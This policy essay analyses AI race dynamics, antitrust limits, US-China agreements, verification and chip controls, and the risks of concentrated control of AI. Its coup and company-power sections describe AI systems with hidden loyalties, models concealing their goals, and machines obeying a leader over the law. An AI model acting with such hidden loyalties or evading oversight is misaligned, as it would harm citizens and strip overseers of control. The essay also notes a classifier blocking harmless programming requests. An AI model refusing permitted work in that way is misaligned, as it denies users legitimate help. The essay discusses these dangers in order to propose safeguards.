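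The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that commits companies to internal controls and outside audits. The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed it on September 29, 2026. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every company increased the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

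### Customers, liability and leads

Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. Banks and hospitals will pay for a model that does not leak their records or invent facts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped to create a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. This can work for failures that harm customers, but customers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack or an epidemic. Safeguards against misuse can also make a product worse for its buyers, as when Fable's new classifier blocked programmers' harmless requests in July.

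In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still describes the race to the top as Anthropic's approach but says it is no longer enough, because work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with capabilities. This assessment has some credibility because Amodei had built a company on the idea, although he also had a commercial interest in how the industry slowed down.

The risk of a catastrophe that would hurt all companies equally does not affect their decisions, but legal liability can, because a court can make the responsible company pay. Liability should deter careless releases that cause ordinary, traceable damage. It deters less when victims cannot prove which model an attacker used, or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Companies can insure against some of their liability, and insurers can demand precautions. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025)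 describes an aggressive race for market share whose leaders speak of AGI in existential terms. An executive who believes that losing the race would end the company may not worry much about a lawsuit several years later.

Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. In the paper's model, firms also release prematurely when being first is valuable enough, and this becomes more likely as their technology becomes more similar.

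Armstrong and his coauthors' model directly supports the claim that a leader can be cautious, since a large enough lead allows complete safety in the model. But caution uses up the lead. A company six months ahead can spend three months on testing and stay ahead, but it can't do so again unless it rebuilds its lead. It also has to know how far ahead it is. Rivals may have unreleased models, and a nervous leader will assume that they do.

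### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, several company heads publicly supported a slowdown, which these models predict they would want. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on September 6 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Six days later, Amodei's essay called for slower improvement in capabilities, though not a halt. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies were joining the call.

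These statements fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, since the executives implied that they would slow down if others did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down, so it has an incentive to say that it would do the same, even if it wouldn't.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If so, a leading company slowed down without an agreement binding its rivals, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would not predict. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the pause set OpenAI back. The company may also have had its own reasons to stop and check, because several companies' models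 had reached real systems during security tests that summer.

By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them.

### A limit measured by perplexity

Companies that agree to slow down need a way to measure how far each one's models have advanced. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

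OpenAI measures this loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This range is narrow for such a large change in ability, so a small measurement error could matter a great deal.

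On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. In Pachocki's version, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats competition as more than a danger, crediting it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

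Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

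Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses can't be compared between companies. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could both have a loss of 0.8 and still differ in ability. A shared test would fix this, but companies would have to keep it secret from the people training the models, since a model that has seen the test will score better than its ability warrants.

A limit on loss also doesn't cover what developers do after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for high-scoring answers, which can make it much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If companies limited only pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

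The objection is persuasive even though it comes from a competitor, because the two models' scores show that a limit on loss would have treated them the same. It counts against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits that combined loss with other measurements. Churchman would have recognized the risk that limiting pretraining loss, the one part of the problem engineers can measure precisely, could make the whole problem look more controlled than it is.

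Pachocki (2026) admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the curves also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify this. In the 2013 model, companies that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions. The disclosure would be safer if it came with proof of how companies behave, such as an inspector's confirmation that a company had stopped at a limit. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays included outside checks.

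### Who gains from a freeze

Critics argued that Anthropic stood to benefit from the slowdown it was asking for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the September essay. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called the proposal a moat, a barrier that protects a leading company from competitors.

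A limit on AI development can protect the leading company or erode its lead, depending on the limit's form. If every company slows down by the same proportion, their order stays the same and the leader's head start, counted in months, gets longer. A fixed ceiling on capability shrinks the lead, because the leader has to stop while the others catch up. Moonshot's Kimi model was about three months behind the best public model in early December, so a ceiling at the best model's level would have ended the leader's advantage by spring if Moonshot had kept up its pace. Companies would then compete on price and service. Rules that require expensive tests would favor any company large enough to pay for them, whatever its rank.

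Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, although Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI with OpenAI's own tactics. Their support would be strange if the plan only protected the leader. They may have hoped to catch up, or shared the concern. Karpf's broader question, whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, applies whatever the executives' motives, because even a sincere executive can set the limit where it suits the company.

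Slowing down would give the public time to repair software and study the models, and in Gan's model a common rule also moves computing power from research to serving customers. But slowing down would also delay any benefits of better models. In the same essay that calls for slowing down, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nobody can say how many such deaths a given delay would cause or prevent.

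### What antitrust law allows

Even if AI companies wanted to agree to limit AI development, American antitrust law might prohibit it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering justifications. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. An agreement among rivals to stop improving their main product is close to the kind that courts condemn automatically.

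Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint limit by saying that competition makes them careless. In 1969 the government also challenged an alleged agreement to slow technology, accusing American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution. The carmakers settled without a trial. Their alleged delay harmed the public, whereas a delay in AI might protect it, but that difference would help AI companies only if a court were willing to consider it.

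Companies have more freedom to cooperate on research and standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards development. A shared test for dangerous capabilities fits this guidance much better than an agreement on how many models to release or what to charge. Such work could still violate antitrust law. Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring saw possible antitrust concerns even in the White House accord, whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards.

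Each company can also set a limit for itself, which may be why Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt individually. A company that decides alone makes no agreement, though a court might infer one if rivals met first and then announced identical limits. But independent promises give rivals the least assurance. A contract with inspections and penalties would do far more to end a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also look the most like a cartel.

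Companies can legally campaign together for legislation, and a statute could require common limits or exempt a supervised agreement from antitrust law. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would impose some limits. An American statute would solve the antitrust problem for companies in the United States, but it could not by itself bind developers in China.

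## Competition between states

A company can sue a rival that breaks a contract, and a legislature can impose the same rule on both, but no authority has that power over rival governments. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI and one of them cheated, the other could complain, retaliate or withdraw, but nobody could compel the cheater to stop. States also have more at stake. A company that is careful while its rivals hurry may lose customers, but a state in that position fears losing a war.

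Trust is easier for governments than for AI companies in one respect. Nearly all the most capable models come from these two countries, so each government has to trust one main rival, while a company may have to trust seven.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, which may leave the first state in more danger than before.

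Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defense, and when states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade another country, but a navy that protects a country's own shipping can also cut off a rival's.

| | Rivals can tell defense from offense | Rivals cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense has the advantage** | Very stable | A dilemma exists, but states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
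| **Offense has the advantage** | No dilemma, but a state that wants to attack may do so | Most dangerous |

Two states can escalate their competition in AI through decisions that are each reasonable given what their officials know. Suppose an American agency uses a model to find flaws in the software that runs the country's power grid, so that engineers can repair them. Chinese utilities use some of the same software. Officials in Beijing learn that the agency can find these flaws, but they cannot tell whether it reports them all for repair or saves some for an attack. In case it is saving some, they pay for a similar model and keep a few flaws secret. American officials discover this, take it as evidence of hostile intent and speed up their own program.

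Flaw-finding models probably belong in the most dangerous cell for now, because outsiders cannot tell what a government will do with them and attackers may benefit from them before defenders do. Faster repairs would move them toward the top of the table. Some precautions are clearly defensive, such as moving a government's own networks to stronger encryption, which does not threaten anyone's power grid.

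Jervis's account applies to states that fear each other. If one of them instead wants to dominate, reassuring it only gives it an opportunity to do so, and a government usually can't be sure which kind of rival it has.

### "We cannot slow down because China will not"

Many Americans who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing down, because they expect that China would then overtake the United States. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, a podcast from September 2026, takes its title from this worry. The full argument against slowing down has four premises: that a lead in AI is decisive, that China would not slow down in return, that slowing down would lose the lead, and that winning is safe.

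A lead in AI could be decisive in two ways. A country might use its best models to speed up AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing, or it might use them to disable a rival's networks before the rival could respond. There is some historical reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. A lead of a few months leaves even less time to equip an army. But an atomic bomb does not help physicists design the next one, so this precedent is weak evidence about AI that speeds up AI research.

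Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a more modest claim when he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead can be useful for defense without being decisive, and it may make sense to give up some of such a lead for safety.

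The main evidence that China would not reciprocate a slowdown is that it has never promised one and its companies have kept releasing stronger models. Its official statements suggest otherwise. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Xi as saying on September 24 that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. Xi added that they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", though China would also have reason to say this if it wanted American chips.

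China gives up nothing by making these statements, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. But the American record is no more encouraging. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at that summit while Trump resisted curbs. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has also said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. A Chinese official could therefore argue that China cannot slow down because America will not.

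The best objection to this premise is that nobody has tested it by offering China a limit that both sides could verify. China's answer would probably depend on the terms. A fixed ceiling on capability would let countries that are behind catch up, which gives Beijing some reason to accept one and Washington some reason not to propose it.

A country that slows down may lose its lead, depending on how fast its follower can progress independently. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind American models, so an American pause of that length could erase the lead. But Chinese developers have rented American-designed chips abroad and trained their models on the answers of American models, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. And if chip restrictions halved the pace of Chinese progress, American companies could halve their own pace and keep the same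 lead in ability.

One question in the Brookings discussion was whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats. A government can act on many of the immediate threats without slowing AI training, for example by getting hospitals to install security patches or companies to protect their model weights from theft. Protecting weights also helps a leading country keep its lead.

It may be safer for the United States to win the AI race than for China, because American courts, elections and newspapers can restrain the winner. People who think winning is safe usually mean this, but it does not help if the developers cannot control what they have built, and a close race gives them less time to learn how. The race is also dangerous before anyone has won, because a government that expects a permanent defeat has reason to sabotage its rival's data centers, or to attack while it still can.

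The premises are also in tension. A more decisive lead is more dangerous to leave with one government, and a rival will risk more to prevent that, while losing some of a less decisive lead does less harm. The argument is most persuasive if a lead matters a good deal but not enough to provoke an attack, and if the leader's engineers can already control what they build. Those conditions may hold for some military uses of AI, but they are less plausible for superintelligence, the case for which people most often make the argument.

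### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is planned for November.

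According to Berkowitz, the White House fact sheet describes the same dialogue and channel but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". It says both sides agreed to adopt the term, though the Chinese list uses "AI". The Chinese list contains no limit on capabilities, no shared test and no inspections. Berkowitz also pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

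The channel could still prevent a disaster. If a security test like those of that summer let an American model into a Chinese power company's network, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. That would reduce the misunderstandings that worsen a security dilemma, even if it did not slow the race. Analysts took a similar view of the whole summit. It produced no major breakthroughs, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

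Before the November dialogue, Bessent described it as a way to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would go further than the September text. If both countries measured dangerous abilities the same way, they could at least write a limit that meant the same thing in each.

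Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency Xinhua, does not mention that agreement. It reports that Xi called more generally for coordination on AI's security risks and for permanent human control. Even if both governments understood the promise the same way, it would be very hard to check, because an officer who takes two seconds to approve a model's list of targets is still formally involved.

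The dispute over chips remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI would need ways for each side to verify that the other is complying. These must reveal large violations early enough for the other side to respond, even if they miss some small ones. That is hard when the leading developers are only months apart.

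Chips are the easiest part to check. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, with machinery that is extremely hard to copy. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory, then count the chips in data centers. The largest data centers are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings and cooling equipment.

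It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. From outside, a data center used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and that the developer keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they arrived at the same snapshots. Chip makers would first have to add recording software that the owners could not disable.

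Algorithms are much harder to check, because a researcher can carry a new training method across a border in their head. Better methods also weaken any limit on chips. If they doubled what a chip could achieve every year, after three years a limit of 10,000 chips would permit work that had needed 80,000 at the start. Small projects may also escape notice, because someone who already has a model's weights can train it further for a new purpose with far fewer chips than it took to build.

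Inspections can be dangerous. Inspectors may need to see a developer's code, data and weights to confirm what it trained, and a rival would want to steal all of these. They would also learn where the data centers are and how well guarded they are, which would help a saboteur. Engineers could try to build a sealed device that examines the records and reports only whether the developer kept to the limit, but each government would then worry about who had built the device.

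### Missiles and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a version of this problem for missiles. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

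The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one. American inspectors X-rayed sections of the missiles as they left the factory. The images showed enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the whole design. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

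Verification failed for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons program after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it only in 1992.

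Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits broke down within a few years, partly over access to Russian military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the whole convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defense and business secrets at risk.

Missiles were large, easy to count and useful only for war. A laboratory that grows bacteria for a weapon can fit into an ordinary building and look like one that makes vaccines. Big AI data centers are large, as missiles were, but have many peaceful uses. A small team working on algorithms needs little space, and its work also has many peaceful uses. The two countries could therefore probably verify a limit on the largest training runs if they accepted some intrusion. A ban on dangerous AI research of any size would be about as hard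 to enforce as the ban on biological weapons.

### Chips and distillation

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 without any agreement. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting the chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, was meant to stop this. It requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there.

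Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a frontier model. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

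The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that dealers there would pass them on to China. American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption. At the same time, the government formally dropped a set of unenforced controls dating from January 2025, including the export category for model weights.

Chinese developers also face restrictions from American AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defenses against distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. The companies have a commercial interest in preventing distillation, but there is also a safety argument, since a developer can copy a model's skill at programming without copying the classifiers that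 block misuse. Distillation is difficult to stop completely because each question can look like ordinary use, and a developer can spread its questions over many accounts.

The two kinds of restriction already seem to be delaying Chinese AI releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi, normally has about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

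If every new Kimi started 64 days behind the best public model, as K3.1 Pro did, Moonshot's average lag would be roughly five months with a release every six months, and eight months with one a year. If the restrictions slowed Moonshot from the first pace to the second, they would therefore add about three months to its lag. The delay would be longer if each new model also started further behind, and the restrictions would achieve less if another Chinese company released a strong model between Kimi releases.

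Those three months make AI safer only if somebody uses them for that purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as protection for national security and does not call for American developers to slow down or test more. Developers could spend all three months extending their lead. The extra time helps anyone defending a network against open Chinese models, but it does not make the American models safer.

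The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Before the September summit, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. These commentators have an interest in calling the controls futile, but Bessent gave their point some support in November. He said China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it could buy with a license, as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

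Chip controls buy time, perhaps a few years, but intensify the race over a longer period. American officials see the November rule as closing a loophole in a defensive policy. Beijing can easily see it as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, which would worsen the security dilemma. If China does succeed in making its own advanced chips, the United States will lose the power to withhold them, and inspectors will find it harder to count chips that never pass through a foreign factory. Before then, Washington could offer licenses to Chinese companies in exchange for inspections of their data centers.

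## Arguments for and against entrusting AI to governments

Export licenses, inspections and limits on training would give governments more power over AI. Whether this makes people safer depends on how officials use that power. Entrusting AI to a government can mean letting it set rules for developers, letting its agencies use the models, or letting it own AI companies or direct what they build.

### Kinds of power and kinds of trust

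A police force that uses an AI model may gain a new way to watch people. An agency that can block the model's release doesn't gain that power, though it might hold back a useful product or favor one company. A government that owns the developer can decide what the next model is trained to do, and it must also regulate a company whose profits it shares.

People may doubt a government's competence or its intentions. They may question whether courts, legislatures and the press could stop officials who broke the law. They may also worry about future officeholders, because a government usually keeps its powers after the officials who asked for them leave.

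| | Competence | Intentions | Legal restraint | Later officeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting rules** | Can officials tell a dangerous model from a harmless one? | Will they favor companies that support them? | Can a company appeal to a court? | Could a new government refuse licenses for political reasons? |
| **Using models** | Will staff notice a model's mistakes? | Will they use it against opponents? | Will outsiders learn how they use it? | Who inherits the tools and the data? |
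| **Owning or directing** | Can they run a company at the frontier? | Do they want safety, profit or power? | Who regulates a company the government owns? | Who chooses the next model's goals? |

Judgments about a government's motives, competence and respect for the law can differ even for a single decision. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models in June 2026, officials may have sincerely wanted to protect American networks. But Anthropic could comply only by shutting its models off for everyone, which counts against the officials' competence. Outsiders could not properly judge whether the order was legal without seeing its text.

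An agency's competence can be a reason for concern. Someone who thinks the NSA is better than any other agency at finding software flaws may, for that reason, want a court to supervise its use of the best models. The same person might be glad to have the NSA advise on which models are dangerous.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some inventions might be so dangerous that only very powerful governments could prevent a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

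Nuclear weapons were a gray ball, because building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost anyone could then have destroyed a city, and it was only luck that physics made it harder. His argument has four steps:

1. If invention continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the way the world is governed changes.
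2. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from preparing an attack, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
3. Milder remedies do not protect against all such capabilities.
4. General protection would therefore require much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance above them.

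Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The first step is the hypothesis itself, which Bostrom considers an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom supports the third step by arguing against the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other scientists can make the same discovery. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction helps little if one such person is enough to cause it. He guesses that halving their number would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

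To show what sufficient policing might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems classify what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. States might have only hours or days to act after a dangerous discovery, so they would need to build it before knowing whether they needed it, perhaps leaving it mostly unused.

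Bostrom acknowledges that the remedy could also be a catastrophe. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a bad world government might never permit an alternative that showed people a better way to live. In his paper, he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

The comparison depends heavily on whether people could recover from a bad government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Panopticon would cut the chance of devastation over the next century from 10 percent to 1 percent, but that each year there is a 0.2 percent chance that somebody takes over the system and uses it to rule permanently. Over a century, the chance of such a takeover is about 18 percent. For a person who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as devastation, this added risk would cancel out the 9-point reduction in the risk of devastation. If voters could remove the new rulers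 after a few years, the added risk would be far smaller.

Even if the argument for entrusting AI to governments succeeds, it supports only some ways of doing so. It supports giving governments the power to stop acts that nearly everyone abhors, such as releasing a deadly virus, but they don't need to own AI companies to have that power. Stronger national governments would also do little about a race between states, because addressing one requires governance above the national level. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

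### How AI could remove a check on rulers

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In August 1991, hard-liners in Moscow tried to seize power, but commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check even in established democracies. They describe systems that surpass the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers.

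An army that replaces soldiers with machines has to decide whose orders the machines follow. Its engineers might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The machines would then carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. Engineers could make this choice without anyone planning a coup, because a head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to demand obedience, and the threat of war can rush everyone. A coup would not require the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

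Civilian officials can refuse orders or report them to the press. If a president replaced these officials with AI systems that put presidential instructions first, the government could enforce laws selectively against opponents and watch many more people than human staff could.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Forethought thinks the chief executive of an AI company is most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to its successor. Eventually an army might buy robots designed by one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals, although in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover.

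A small group with exclusive access to the most capable models could gain a decisive advantage even without disloyal machines. A president might restrict a powerful hacking model for good security reasons, keep access for a few officials, and later use it against the army's systems. Narrowing early access to a few trusted defenders therefore makes it harder for criminals to get the model, but it also creates a political risk because those few can more easily use it unchecked.

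This is also an argument against putting all frontier development into one government project. If there were several projects of similar ability, their AI systems could monitor one another. If a single project were far ahead, outside auditors would have weaker tools than the people they were auditing, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Power that citizens entrust to a government may also end up with one of its employees. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the American government puts a director in charge of such a project, and robots secretly loyal to the director later surround the White House.

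Centralization could still reduce other dangers by ending the race between companies, leaving more time for safety work and making it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. Forethought acknowledges these benefits but recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought proposes different safeguards for each danger, and each has a weakness.

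| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Train models to follow the law; divide command of military systems among several people | In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is lawful |
| Hidden loyalty | Let auditors examine models, training data and code; buy military AI from several developers | A leading developer may be better at hiding loyalties than auditors are at finding them |
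| Exclusive access | Share dangerous models with several trusted bodies, including legislators and auditors; record how everyone uses them | Wider access gives thieves and spies more opportunities |

More speculatively, the appendix suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers responsible for responding to any uprising. It also recommends off switches that work even if the AI's training has failed.

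One objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that safeguards can prevent such opportunities. Some protections, such as a supplier's terms of service or a legislature's right to information, are also hard for one person to remove. The reply seems right about opportunists, but a determined leader with a loyal legislature could change the law first, and a model trained to obey the law would then obey the new law.

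Training machines to refuse orders creates another difficulty. When a president and a court disagree, some soldiers will side with each, and their uncertainty slows everyone down. A million copies of one model would probably all decide the same way, so whoever trained it would have great influence over the outcome, even if they meant well. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety of judgment found among human soldiers, provided the developers did not all train them alike.

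Human refusal is an unreliable check, as soldiers have carried out many massacres. A machine that reliably refused to kill civilians would be better than a frightened conscript. Critics can also object that the military scenarios are still remote, because no army has replaced its soldiers with robots. This objection is weaker for surveillance and selective enforcement, which a government could expand with ordinary computers.

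### A company more powerful than a state

Keeping AI away from governments leaves it with companies, which could also become too powerful. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading developers are only months apart. If AI takes over much of AI research, those months could matter far more. For example, if research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months at the old pace.

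The rest of society might then need the leading company's AI for defense against that same AI. Cotra writes that if the police and the army relied on systems that obeyed the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to design weapons that threatened the US military.

It might seem safer to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI controllable, which fits the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. Cotra instead favors two rules:

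- Companies would have to sell outsiders any model that they use internally.
- Companies would have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise.

The sales rule conflicts with caution about dangerous capabilities, because requiring the sale of the unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography could have given attackers the same ability. Forethought's proposal to share such models with several trusted bodies seems safer, though someone would still have to decide which bodies to trust.

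Cotra's scenario also depends on how quickly AI accelerates research. If the acceleration is slow, rivals can catch up and legislators can respond. A government can also physically cut off the electricity, chips and buildings a company needs, as long as it notices the danger before it depends on the company for its own defense. Both of Cotra's rules need an outside party with legal powers to check compliance. Limiting a company's power therefore requires a government that can set and enforce rules, but the government need not own the company.

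### The case for nationalization

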